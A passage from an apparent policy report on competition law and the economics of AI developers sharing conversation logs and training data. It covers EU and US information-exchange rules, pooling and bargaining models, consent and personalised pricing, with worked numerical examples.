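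### The law in late 2026

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how this applies to exchanges of information. If competitors tell each other their intended prices or quantities, the Commission can treat the exchange as a restriction "by object", which means it need not prove any effect on the market. For other exchanges it looks at the effects. It considers whether the information is commercially sensitive, how old it is, whether anyone could work out which firm a figure belongs to, how often the firms exchange it, and how concentrated the market is. The age at which data becomes historic depends on the industry, for instance on how often firms renegotiate prices. Firms can still defend a restrictive exchange if it brings efficiencies,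 consumers get a fair share of them, and the restriction is indispensable.

The guidelines also cover data pools. In principle, each participant should see only its own data and the combined results, and an independent manager can hold the rest. This arrangement suits statistics and would suit joint training, but it works poorly for swapping raw conversations, because a developer can't train on a combined total.

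The United States used to offer more precise rules. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statements on healthcare contained a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and cost data, which other industries used as a guide. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five firms, none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew those statements in 2023, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the agencies said the 2000 guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis.

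Nothing appears to have replaced either document. In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the FTC listed "information and data sharing" among the possible topics. The comment period was originally due to close in April but ran until May 21, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted. The antitrust experts whose answers the Chamber published in November were still asking for guidance.

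Without guidelines, firms have to rely on court decisions and officials' speeches. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes one of each. In July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels. The suit alleges that the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into a common pricing platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and mostly followed the platform's recommendations. The court decided only that the claim could proceed. In September Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether anyone is pooling competitors' non-public information or feeding it back into pricing decisions.

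A settlement proposed in November 2025 with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, gives a rough idea of what the department accepts. RealPage agreed that any non-public lease data used to train its models would be at least twelve months old. That rule is stricter than a log exchange would need, because it covers a pricing tool and an AI assistant does not set prices. But this is one of the few cases in which the department has set a minimum age for training data.

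AI developers would also face some suspicion from the start. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A later section covers how the law treats developers' joint safety work.

### Which parts of a log would have to go

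The tests are easiest to apply to summaries, and most summaries of logs fail them. Suppose OpenAI told Anthropic what share of its employment letters users had rated badly. Although that figure averages over many users, it describes a single firm. Combining two firms' figures doesn't help, because each can subtract its own from the total. With five developers, the old American safety zone would still have excluded any figure to which one developer contributed more than a quarter, as a market leader easily would. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* recommends that the agencies adopt similar limits again, citing allegations that Agri Stats, which circulates data among meat producers, anonymised its reports so poorly that firms could recognise one another.

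By contrast, a single conversation reveals almost nothing about the market. The sensitive facts are in a few fields of the logs and in counts across many conversations.

| Field | What a rival could do with it | What to do before sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Approach the customer, or agree to leave the customer alone | Remove |
| Subscription tier, usage limits, advertisements | Learn the terms each group of users gets, and check whether they change | Remove |
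| Time | Follow demand day by day, and date any change in terms | Hold the record back for about a year, then remove the date |
| Prompt | Read prices, offers and business plans that users have typed in | Keep, without those passages |
| Answer | Study the current product, including features still on trial | Keep, if it comes from a model that the developer has since replaced |
| Ratings, edits and retries | Count failures by task | Keep, but fix the number of records per task |

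A year's delay reduces the logs' training value, though less than one might expect. Prompts and users' corrections lose value slowly, and an outdated model's answers were of little use for imitation anyway, as Kleine Buening and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The loss would be greatest for requests about recent events. In the case of the subscriber in Leeds, the rival might learn about the new employment law from another source within the year.

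Business customers' logs are harder to clean. A prompt from a car manufacturer's design department may identify the customer by its content alone. Contracts with such customers also often last a year or more, so their terms stay current for longer. The simplest solution would be to leave these logs out.

The shared logs have to include ratings, but a rival must not learn from them how often the product fails. Suppose A's users ask for 100,000 employment letters a month and rate 4,000 of them badly. A could send B 500 letters that users liked and 500 that they disliked, and it would send the same numbers if users had disliked 40,000. B's engineers can then study the failures without learning the failure rate or the volume of traffic. But if A can find only 80 bad letters, B can infer that A rarely fails at this task. The list of tasks would also reveal what A's users ask for if A drew it up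 from its own traffic, so someone else should write it, although B then loses the chance to learn which requests are common among A's users.

Glad's question about where the outputs go would still apply. B would have to keep the records with the people who train its models and away from those who set prices, usage limits and release dates. Developers in the United States could describe such an arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts about cooperation on safety for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several preferred that route to an exemption by Congress, and one added that the agencies would have to answer promptly.

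## When pooling training data makes both developers better off

A developer that has removed market information from its logs still has to decide whether to share the rest. The models in the previous section don't answer this, because in them a rival learns about demand but its product stays the same. Pooling training data improves both products, so whether the developer gains depends on which improvement affects its profit more.

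### How much data the smaller developer must bring

In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) add this trade-off to the standard model of two competing firms. Each firm has *n* records, and having more records lowers its cost of supplying a unit. This cost follows the learning curve introduced earlier, c(n) = a + b/n^β, where *c* is now cost instead of error. The firms pool all their data or none, and they pool only if both expect a higher profit.

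The researchers' running example is taxi companies that use trip data to schedule drivers. An AI developer would mostly use the data to improve its answers, but they show that the two uses are equivalent in their model, which depends on the cost per unit of useful output. If a better assistant produces a usable letter in one draft instead of two, the letter costs half as much.

Suppose the developers compete in quantities and demand is as before, with *a* in the demand curve at 100. Developer *i* then sells

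q_i = (100(2 − γ) − 2c_i + γc_j)/(4 − γ²)

and its profit is the square of that. A fall in its own cost raises its sales with a weight of 2, and a fall in its rival's cost lowers them with a weight of γ. After pooling, both developers have all *N* records and the same cost, so developer *i* gains if twice its own saving exceeds γ times its rival's saving:

2[c(n_i) − c(N)] > γ[c(n_j) − c(N)]

Putting in the learning curve makes *a* and *b* cancel, and rearranging gives Tsoy and Konstantinov's criterion:

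(2 − γ)(n_i^−β − N^−β) > γ(n_j^−β − n_i^−β)

The left side measures what developer *i* would learn, and the right side measures the lead it would give up. The developer with less data has no lead, so it always wants to pool, and only the one with more data might refuse. Because *b*, the overall usefulness of data, cancels, it affects how much the developers gain but not whether they agree.

If γ = 0.8, β = 1 and the two developers hold 100 units of data in total, the larger developer accepts pooling at a 60/40 split, because the left side of its criterion, 1.2 × (1/60 − 1/100) = 0.0080, exceeds the right side, 0.8 × (1/40 − 1/60) = 0.0067. It refuses at 70/30, where the left side is 0.0051 and the right side is 0.0152. When β = 1, the criterion reduces to n_j/n_i > √(γ/2), so at γ = 0.8 the larger developer accepts only if the smaller one holds more than about 39% of the pooled data.

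If the developers compete in prices, 2 − γ − γ² replaces 2 − γ, and the larger developer becomes harder to persuade to pool its data. The table shows the smallest share of the data that the smaller developer must contribute.

| Substitutability | Quantities, β = 1 | Quantities, β = 0.5 | Prices, β = 1 | Prices, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| γ = 0.8 | 39% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
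| γ = 0.95 | 41% | 39% | 48% | 48% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov stress that firms share more readily when the learning task is harder (lower β) and when their products are less alike. Both effects are real, but the difficulty of the task makes a difference of only one to three points here. Product similarity matters more, especially if the developers compete on price. In that case, developers of close substitutes both gain from pooling only if they have almost equal amounts of data.

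All this assumes that better products bring in more money. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov instead assume that customers regard the two products as interchangeable and spend a fixed part of their income on them, however good they are. The firm with more data then always loses by pooling, because total revenue can't grow and its share falls. Whether a large AI developer should pool its data therefore depends a good deal on whether better assistants would attract new spending or only move subscribers between developers.

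### Sharing part of the data

The larger developer can also offer part of its data. To predict what two developers would agree on, Tsoy and Konstantinov use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of their gains over no deal. They find that the smaller developer shares all its data and the larger one shares a fraction that falls as their products become closer substitutes. When the larger developer has far more data, the fraction shrinks roughly with the ratio of the two datasets' sizes raised to the power β + 2.

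The next table shows the results for γ = 0.8 and a unit cost of 10 + 600/n, with the developers competing in quantities. Under the researchers' approximate formula, the larger developer shares 42% of its data when the split is 60/40 and 10% when it is 70/30.

| Split | Arrangement | Larger's profit | Smaller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | No sharing | 886 | 655 | 1,380 |
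| 60/40 | Bargained | 946 | 789 | 1,559 |
| 60/40 | Full pooling | 900 | 900 | 1,620 |
| 70/30 | No sharing | 1,011 | 496 | 1,321 |
| 70/30 | Bargained | 1,053 | 571 | 1,432 |
| 70/30 | Full pooling | 900 | 900 | 1,620 |

At 70/30, the larger developer would refuse to pool everything, but bargaining makes a deal possible. At 60/40, it would accept full pooling if the only alternative were no deal, so bargaining leaves users with less pooling than they could have had. Even then, the larger developer would gain only 14, or 1.6%, from full pooling, and legal work, engineering or the loss of a few offended subscribers could easily cost more.

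At a 70/30 split, a payment between the developers could work better than withholding data. The smaller developer gains 404 from full pooling and the larger one loses 111, so if the smaller one paid the larger one 200, both would come out ahead and users would get the full benefit of pooling. Tsoy and Konstantinov don't consider such payments.

Under quantity competition, full pooling raises total welfare (profits plus consumer surplus) whenever the firms' unit costs differ by no more than γ/6 of the highest price anyone would pay. That limit is 13.3 here. The costs differ by 5 at 60/40 and by 11.4 at 70/30, so both cases qualify. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At 80/20 the difference is 22.5, but total welfare still rises from 2,654 to 3,420. However, a rise in total welfare is of little help to the larger developer, which can veto the deal.

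### The consent cap

Tsoy and Konstantinov mention consent in two short remarks. If people must agree before a firm shares their data, the firm can share at most the records of those who consent. Under full pooling, each firm then has its own data plus its rival's consented data. Under bargaining, consent caps the fraction of its data that each firm can offer.

Limiting the swap to consented records can prevent a deal as well as shrink it, as this report's own example shows. Suppose the larger developer has 60 units of data, its rival has 40, and a quarter of each developer's users opt in. The larger developer sends 15 units and receives 10. Its cost falls from 20 to 18.6, but its rival's falls from 25 to 20.9, and the larger developer's profit drops from 886 to 878. It would have accepted a swap of all the data but refuses this one, because the first extra records help the smaller developer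 most. With these numbers, the larger developer agrees to swap all consented records only if about 58% or more of users opt in.

It could still agree to a smaller exchange, sending fewer than 12.5 units for the 10 it receives. Under bargaining, the cap first affects the smaller developer, which would otherwise have shared all its data. If half of each developer's users opt in, the larger one can still offer the 42% it would have offered without the cap, but the smaller one has only half as much to trade. A small developer therefore has more reason than a large one to persuade its users to consent.

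### Competing on quality alone

Many people use AI assistants without paying, so a developer can't win them with a lower price. Colin-Mourre and colleagues study firms that compete only on the quality of their predictions. Their examples include search engines, which are free, and hotel-booking sites, where the hotels set the prices.

A firm with *n* records has precision P(n), the probability that a customer who visits it accepts its offer. Precision also attracts visitors. Firm *i*'s market share is

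P(N_i)^r / (sum of all firms' P(N)^r + outside attractiveness)

where N_i is the data it has after sharing, *r* measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision, and the last term stands for firms outside the arrangement. Profit is market share multiplied by precision. Data received from a rival raise both factors, whereas data given to a rival lower the first.

A contract specifies how much of each firm's data every other firm receives. It is Pareto-optimal if no other contract would make one firm better off without making another worse off, and this definition doesn't count effects on customers. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a contract is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one firm receives all the data. If no firm has all of it, some further exchange can raise every firm's profit. This is encouraging for sharing, but a Pareto-optimal contract need not be fair.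 For example, a contract under which the largest firm takes all the data and gives nothing back is Pareto-optimal, even though its rivals lose customers.

The contract selected from the many available raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, which multiplies its precision by some factor. Every other firm receives just enough data to multiply its precision by that same factor. Because every firm's precision grows by the same proportion, no firm gains customers at another's expense.

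Suppose there are two developers, no outside firm, *r* = 1 and P(n) = n/(n + 50). If the developers start with 60 and 40 units of data, the larger one receives all 40 of its rival's units and its precision rises from 54.5% to 66.7%, a factor of 1.22. The smaller one's precision must rise by the same factor, from 44.4% to 54.3%, which requires about 19 of the larger one's 60 units. Each then earns 22% more. If they start with 90 and 10 units, the larger developer already has nearly all the data, so its precision rises by less than 4% and its rival receives less than half a unit in return.

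| Split | Arrangement | Larger's precision | Smaller's precision | Average user's | Larger's profit | Smaller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | No sharing | 54.5% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 30.1 | 20.0 |
| 60/40 | Equal gain | 66.7% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 36.7 | 24.4 |
| 60/40 | Full pooling | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 90/10 | No sharing | 64.3% | 16.7% | 54.5% | 51.1 | 3.4 |
| 90/10 | Equal gain | 66.7% | 17.3% | 56.5% | 52.9 | 3.6 |
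| 90/10 | Full pooling | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Profits are successful visits per 100 users. Users do best under full pooling in both cases. At 60/40, the equal-gain contract gives them about two thirds of the possible improvement. At 90/10, it gives them about a sixth, and the smaller developer's users notice almost no improvement.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on about 41,000 hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer would book, and measured how accuracy grew with the amount of data. They divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms. The equal-gain contract raised profits by 8% in the worst case, with two unequal firms and an easy version of the task, and by 68% in the best case, with many similar firms and a hard version.

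No actual customers chose between the firms, so these figures come from putting a measured accuracy curve into the profit formula. The high figure also calls for caution because the total amount of data was fixed. With ten firms, even the largest began with only about 3,000 bookings, and it received more than six times as many under the contract. The researchers call the rise in gains with the number of firms artificial. The most unequal split in the two-firm markets was 62.5/37.5, so the 90/10 example is a better guide to a market with one dominant developer than anything in the Expedia test.

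### Safeguard or market sharing?

The equal-gain contract leaves the firms' relative market shares unchanged. In the 60/40 example, the larger developer has 55% of users both before and after the exchange. Colin-Mourre and colleagues consider this the contract's main attraction, because a firm need not fear losing customers by sharing its data.

A competition authority might see this contract differently, because Article 101 lists market sharing as an example of a forbidden agreement. The contract divides the data so that neither developer takes users from the other. In the developers' defence, it doesn't limit what either may sell. A developer that builds a better algorithm or hires better engineers can still win its rival's users, and the formula for dividing the data doesn't refer to market shares.

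Copying the other 41 units to the smaller developer would cost almost nothing and would raise its precision from 54.3% to 66.7%. At 60/40, the larger developer would still earn more than without sharing (33.3 against 30.1), so withholding those units isn't necessary to secure its agreement and only gets it a better deal.

The argument for withholding some data is stronger at a 70/30 split, because the larger developer would refuse full pooling. The equal-gain contract gives the smaller developer 7.5 units and raises both profits by 14%. But the larger developer could give about 40 units and be no worse off than without sharing, and the average user's precision would then be 63% instead of 57%. If the developers had to show that users get a fair share and that each restriction is indispensable, as European law requires, they would have trouble defending 7.5 units when the larger one could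 give 40 without losing profit.

### When prices can move

The equal-gain contract keeps relative market shares constant only if prices don't change. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) lets prices adjust and assumes that the two products differ only in quality. All users would prefer the better model at the same price, but some care about quality more than others. If the two firms share fully, their models become equally good and, as in Bertrand's model of price competition, both firms' revenues fall to zero. Users would get two excellent models for free, but neither firm would take part.

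Both firms do better when only the weaker one shares its data. The stronger firm's model improves, the gap between the products widens, and both firms can charge more. Suppose the stronger firm's model has a quality of 0.8 and the weaker firm's 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the shared data raise the stronger model to 0.9. Under Werner and colleagues' formulas, the stronger firm's revenue rises by 43% and the weaker firm's by 27%.

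Users fare much worse than the firms. The weaker model doesn't improve, yet its price rises by 30%. More than half of the existing customers of either product end up worse off, and total consumer surplus grows by only about 1%. Both developers would sign this deal, but it fails the Pareto test. The weaker firm in this example wouldn't want its rival's data even for free, because a closer match in quality would push its own price down.

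Werner and colleagues also designed a training procedure in which both firms contribute and neither loses revenue at any step. The stronger firm's model reaches the best possible quality, and the weaker firm's model improves only as far as it can without reducing the stronger firm's revenue. The procedure again works by keeping a gap in quality between the two models.

Full pooling would probably not drive revenues to zero, because AI assistants also differ in ways other than quality. Users' habits, saved conversations and preferences about tone keep γ below 1. The result is still a reason for caution about the equal-gain contract, because raising both models' precision by the same percentage widens the absolute gap between them, from 10.1 to 12.3 percentage points in the 60/40 example. That may not matter if the assistants are free, but if users pay for subscriptions, it could let both developers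 raise their prices.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, two firms with equal amounts of data always gain by pooling it. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, find that even identical firms can lose from sharing if they gather data by using their products and always run at full capacity. Pooling raises every firm's output at once, which pushes the price down. Whether the firms lose depends on how much the price falls over the range of output that pooling adds. A developer could hold back some output if it had spare data-centre capacity, but not if it had committed to keeping its machines in use.

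### Different data and an uncertain curve

Both main models assume that the firms' records come from the same population. Tsoy and Konstantinov relax this assumption in an appendix, where each firm estimates an average for its own customers and the two averages differ. The more the customers differ, the less each firm learns from the other's data, until pooling has no benefit. But the condition for agreeing to pool is still n_j/n_i > √(γ/2), because the differences reduce both firms' gains by the same proportion.

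That result depends on the task being simple. If pooling also raises γ, as it might for the earlier pair of developers, one with mostly coding logs and the other with mostly legal letters, an acceptable deal can become unacceptable.

Pooling can also reduce users' choice of models. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) examines providers that choose their models to win as many users as possible. As its title indicates, giving all of them better data can leave users with worse predictions overall. This could happen if providers with poor data build different models, so that most people find one that suits them, while providers with good data all build the same one.

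Developers also differ in what they can do with the same records. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that if each firm has its own learning curve, a firm is more willing to share when its own model still has a lot to gain from data and its rival's has little. At 70/30, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the larger developer would agree to full pooling if its own *b* were at least 2.2 times its rival's. This might describe a large company with a neglected product, though one would usually expect the developer with more data to have better engineers too.

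The equal-gain contract needs more than a rough idea of the curve, since the parties must know P at almost every amount of data in order to calculate what each receives. For the Expedia test, the researchers trained 20 models at each of 20 dataset sizes and interpolated between them. Doing this with large language models would be extremely expensive, and the developers would first have to agree on a test of quality, which is hard when even users' own ratings mislead. (The contract also gives firms little reason to understate their data, provided the curve flattens steadily; a later section takes up honesty.)

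However, both developers can still gain if the contract assumes the wrong curve. Suppose they divide the data at 60/40 using n/(n + 50) when precision really follows n/(n + 20). The larger developer gains 11% and the smaller one 13%, instead of 22% each. If precision follows n/(n + 200), they gain 47% and 34%. Their market shares shift slightly in both cases.

Simulations of joint training are consistent with Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) tests a joint training scheme that includes payments between participants. When competition between them became nine times as intense, the scheme's improvement over a baseline shrank by 65% on a simple image-recognition task but by only 24% on the hardest one. For AI developers, this would mean that close rivals have most to gain from sharing data about tasks that their models still do badly.

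### A third developer

A deal between two developers needs only their agreement, but a third developer can break it up. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) calls an exchange stable if no group of firms could leave, share data only among themselves and all do better even if the remaining firms pooled all their data.

In their simplest case, three identical firms share all their data and each has a third of the market. Any two of them can leave the third out and take half the market each. But the excluded firm can then offer all its data to one of the pair and ask for very little in return. That firm moves ahead of its former partner, the excluded firm gets some customers instead of none, and the new arrangement is no more stable than the old one. The researchers prove that there may be no stable exchange when market shares follow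 a formula like Colin-Mourre and colleagues'. A stable exchange does exist if firms that leave together must split their revenue equally, because a firm that is doing well then has no reason to join a weaker one. One also exists if all customers go to the most accurate firm, though it may then leave some firms out.

Their example exaggerates the danger, because in it a firm that receives no data from others has no customers. Suppose instead that three developers have 50 units of data each, with the precision curve used above. If all three pool their data, each gets 25 successful visits per 100 users. If two leave and pool only with each other, they get 24.2 each, so they stay. But if users react more sharply to quality (*r* = 2), the two that leave get 26.0 each, and the third falls to 11.0, below the 16.7 it got before any sharing.

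An agreement that anyone may join can still fail to attract the firms whose data the others most want. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider an agreement whose signatories share data only with each other, and show that every firm with less data than the largest signatory also wants to sign. Any firms that stay out are therefore the ones with the most data.

A strong outsider can make the other firms more willing to share. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies two retailers that each know part of what determines a customer's taste. Suppose there is no outsider, and both retailers would guess correctly for 60% of customers, only the first for 11%, only the second for 25%, and neither for 4%. Customers choose at random between retailers that offer the right product, so the first sells to 41% of customers and the second to 55%. If they pooled their data, both would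 always guess correctly and each would sell to 50%. The second retailer refuses because it would lose sales.

A mediator can still help both retailers by collecting their data and passing on only what concerns the 4% whom neither can serve. Each retailer then gains two points, and neither loses a customer. The equivalent for AI developers would be to share only the logs of tasks at which both their models fail. This avoids the larger developer's usual objection because it brings in sales that neither developer had.

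When a giant that always guesses correctly joins the market, the retailers sell to 25.5% and 32.5% of customers without sharing. If they pool everything, each sells to 33.3%. The second retailer now agrees to pool, because most of the customers it gives up to the first are ones it would otherwise have shared with the giant. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that a giant can also make a worthwhile exchange unprofitable when the retailers' combined data still leave some customers' tastes uncertain. Where a giant does make pooling worthwhile, the developers most likely to pool their logs are the ones trying to catch up with a leader, and the leader's own users would not benefit.

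## Whose records are shared, and what changes when users decide

A log also shows how firmly its user prefers one assistant, which the models so far leave out because they treat all users' records as interchangeable. When the subscriber in Leeds typed that a competitor had got the law right, she told her developer that she was close to leaving. The developer could respond with a personalised price, meaning a price or offer set for one user based on data about them. A rival that received her records could do the same, so whether users gain depends on which users the rival learns about.

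### Two assistants at the ends of a line

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, examine this with Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition. Users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with firm A at 0 and firm B at 1. A firm's product is ideal for a user at the same point on the line. For any other user, the product's value falls by *t* times her distance from the firm, so *t* is the loss from the worst possible match. The product is worth *v* to each user before any such loss, and *v* is more than 2*t*, so every user buys from one firm or the other. Serving her costs the firms nothing. All amounts below are in units of *t*, so a price of 0.5 means half of *t*.

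B knows every user's position and can set each of them a personalised price. A has no such information and has to post one price for everyone, which B sees before making its own offers.

If A posts a price *p*, a user at position θ has a total cost of *p* + θ with A. With B, her total cost is at least 1 − θ, since B won't charge less than zero. A therefore keeps only the users to the left of (1 − *p*)/2. Its profit, *p*(1 − *p*)/2, is highest at a price of 0.5, where A serves the left quarter of the line. B serves everyone else and charges each user 2θ − 0.5, the most she will pay before switching to A.

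Suppose the subscriber in Leeds is at 0.4 and currently uses B. A suits her better, but B charges her only 0.3 while A charges 0.5. If *t* is $20 a month, those prices are $6 and $10. A quarter of all users likewise use the assistant that suits them less, because B knows enough about them to offer a discount.

If B gives A her record, both firms bid for her. B can't price below zero, so A wins her at a price of 0.2, and her total cost falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A user at 0.1 already uses A and pays 0.5, but once A knows how strongly she prefers its product, it charges her 0.8. A user at 0.9 pays B 1.3, which B would have to cut to 0.8 if A learned about her.

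Sharing also changes A's posted price, because users whom A can identify no longer pay it. Suppose B shares the records of everyone between a point ε and 0.5, with ε no higher than 0.25. Only users to the left of ε, who strongly prefer A, then pay A's posted price, so A raises it to 1 − 2ε. This makes A a worse alternative for B's loyal users, so B raises their prices by the same amount.

| Users whose records B gives to A | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | User welfare |
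|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 9/16 | 11/16 | v − 1 |
| All | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | v − 3/4 |
| From 1/4 to 3/8 | 11/64 | 35/64 | 23/32 | v − 63/64 |
| From 1/4 to 1/2 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 11/16 | v − 15/16 |
| Nearly all from 0 to 1/2 | near 1/4 | near 3/4 | near 1 | near v − 5/4 |

User welfare is average consumer surplus after subtracting the loss from mismatch. Users do best under full sharing, but the firms together lose 3/16, so no payment from A to B could make both agree.

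Sharing the records of users between 1/4 and 1/2 harms no user and gives everyone the assistant that suits her better. But A gains exactly what B loses, so the firms have no joint reason to share. If B shares only the records of users between 1/4 and 3/8, the firms together gain a little too. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that no other arrangement earns the firms more without harming any user. A would still have to pay B for the records.

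Both firms gain without payment if B shares nearly the whole left half. Users then pay as much on average as they would if neither firm had any data and both posted a price of 1. More generally, B agrees to share the subset from ε to 1/2 without payment only if ε is below 0.19, but users gain on average only if ε is above 0.21. So any such deal that both firms would sign without payment leaves users worse off on average.

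Two developers swapping logs wouldn't need to pay each other if each alone knew half of the users and they shared mirror-image subsets, because both would gain equally. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also consider four equal groups of users, known to A, to B, to both or to neither. Full sharing again lowers profits and raises average user welfare, here from v − 1 to v − 7/8. But users whom neither firm knows lose 1/3 each, even though the firms had no data about them to share, because posted prices rise from 2/3 to 1.

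### Asking for consent

Requiring users' consent might lead the firms to share only records whose sharing harms nobody. In *Selling Data to a Competitor*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023) add a stage in which each user decides whether B may share her record. The firms then choose which consenting users' records to share to maximise their joint profit. In one equilibrium, B shares only the records of users between 1/4 and 3/8, and nobody loses. This outcome holds as long as the users to the left of 1/4 refuse consent.

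Consent can also fail completely in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model. If the whole left half consents, A's posted price can rise to v − 0.5, and B then captures the product's full value to users in the right half. A left-half user who refused would face that posted price, so refusing doesn't help her. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz argue that users would settle on the good equilibrium, because no other outcome that harms no user gives users more in total. Settling on it requires hundreds of millions of people to expect the same thing of one another.

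The following extension is this report's own derivation. Suppose the firms promise to share the record of every user who agrees, and they ask only users between some small δ and 0.5. Many outcomes between the good one and the bad one then become possible:

1. Suppose that users between a cut-off *x* and 0.5 accept, that those between δ and *x* refuse, and that *x* is no higher than 0.25. A can't tell the refusers from the people whom nobody asked.
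2. A's posted price wins only users who are to the left of both *x* and (1 − *p*)/2. Up to a price of 1 − 2*x*, A can charge more without losing anyone. Above it, A's profit is *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which falls as *p* rises beyond 0.5. So A posts 1 − 2*x*.
3. A user at θ who accepts pays A 1 − 2θ. If she refuses, she pays A's posted price of 1 − 2*x* or takes an offer from B that leaves her exactly as well off. Her own choice is too small to change the posted price.
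4. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing when θ is at least *x*, and worse when θ is below *x*. This is the behaviour assumed in step 1, so every cut-off from δ to 0.25 is an equilibrium.
5. A cut-off above 0.25 can't last. A would post 0.5, and the refusers between 0.25 and the cut-off would do better by accepting.

The table gives the results for δ = 0.05.

| Cut-off | A's posted price | Joint profit | User welfare |
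|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | 0.50 | 0.688 | v − 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.688 | v − 0.938 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.760 | v − 1.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.890 | v − 1.140 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.948 | v − 1.198 |

At a cut-off of 0.10, the firms ask 45% of users, and eight in nine of them accept. The 55% who aren't asked lose 0.3 each, or $6 a month if *t* is $20. Many who accept also lose. A user at 0.15 pays 0.7 if she accepts and 0.8 if she refuses, but she would have paid 0.5 if the firms had asked nobody. She is therefore worse off, even though her consent is voluntary and fully informed. Only users between 0.25 and 0.5 gain.

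The cut-off depends on what users expect. If they think most people will accept, they expect a high posted price for anyone who refuses, so they accept too and the price rises. No user would be worse off at a cut-off of 0.25 than at a lower one, but the firms together gain nothing at 0.25, so they would have an interest in a consent screen that shows users how many others have already agreed.

User welfare also depends on the promise to share every consenting user's record. If firms could choose among the consenting users at a cut-off of 0.10, they would share only the records of users between 0.10 and 0.30. Users between 0.30 and 0.50 would stay with B at a higher price than before, and user welfare would fall to v − 1.26.

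In the model, the harm begins when B shares records with A about people who already use A. An AI developer already has logs of its current users, so a rival's records would add less to what it knows about them. The danger is greatest for people who use both assistants or have recently switched. If B shared only the records of people who use B and not A, δ would be 0.25, and users could reach only the harmless equilibrium.

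### Users who send their own records

The firms in this model never ask users in the right half, who have the most to gain. Each of these users would save 0.5 if A knew her position, all of it at B's expense. The derivation can be extended by letting any user send her record to A without B's agreement. Everyone in the right half then does so, and users in the left half again follow some cut-off *x* between 0 and 0.25. User welfare is v − 3/4 + *x*², which is never lower than under full sharing and can reach v − 11/16. If the cut-off is below 0.25, users to its left still lose. The firms' joint profit is at most 1/2, so they would never choose to offer users this arrangement.

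Users could do better still if neither firm started with their data. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) let each user decide what to prove to each seller about her tastes. In one equilibrium on the same line, users in the middle half reveal their positions to both firms, which then compete hard for them. Users near either end reveal their positions only to the distant firm. That firm drops its price to zero, and the nearer firm, which can't tell exactly how strongly they prefer it, charges 0.5. Without any disclosure, both firms would charge 1. Disclosure makes every user better off and cuts the average user's total cost, including the mismatch, from 1.25 to 0.625.

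A choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing is enough here because the firms compete, but it never helps users who face a monopolist. A user who reveals exactly what the product is worth to her pays that amount, so users who value it at more than the posted price stay silent, and the monopolist has no reason to lower that price. Ali and colleagues show that users can still gain by revealing a range. Suppose users' values for the product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A monopolist without data charges 1/2. If users can prove that their value is between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on, the monopolist does best by charging the bottom of each range. More people buy, average consumer surplus rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

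These gains are possible but not certain, because the same rules also allow equilibria in which users gain nothing or end up worse off. Ali and colleagues therefore suggest that intermediaries or regulators could help coordinate what people disclose. If disclosing also leaves users slightly worse off from the loss of privacy, the result for competing firms still holds, but the result for the monopolist doesn't.

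Loyal users of an AI assistant can't easily follow this strategy, because it requires them to hide their preferences from the developer they like best, which already has their logs. They can still show a rival that they are worth competing for. In this respect, a right to transfer their own records may be worth more to users than an invitation to join an exchange that the developers designed.

### What one person's data reveals about another

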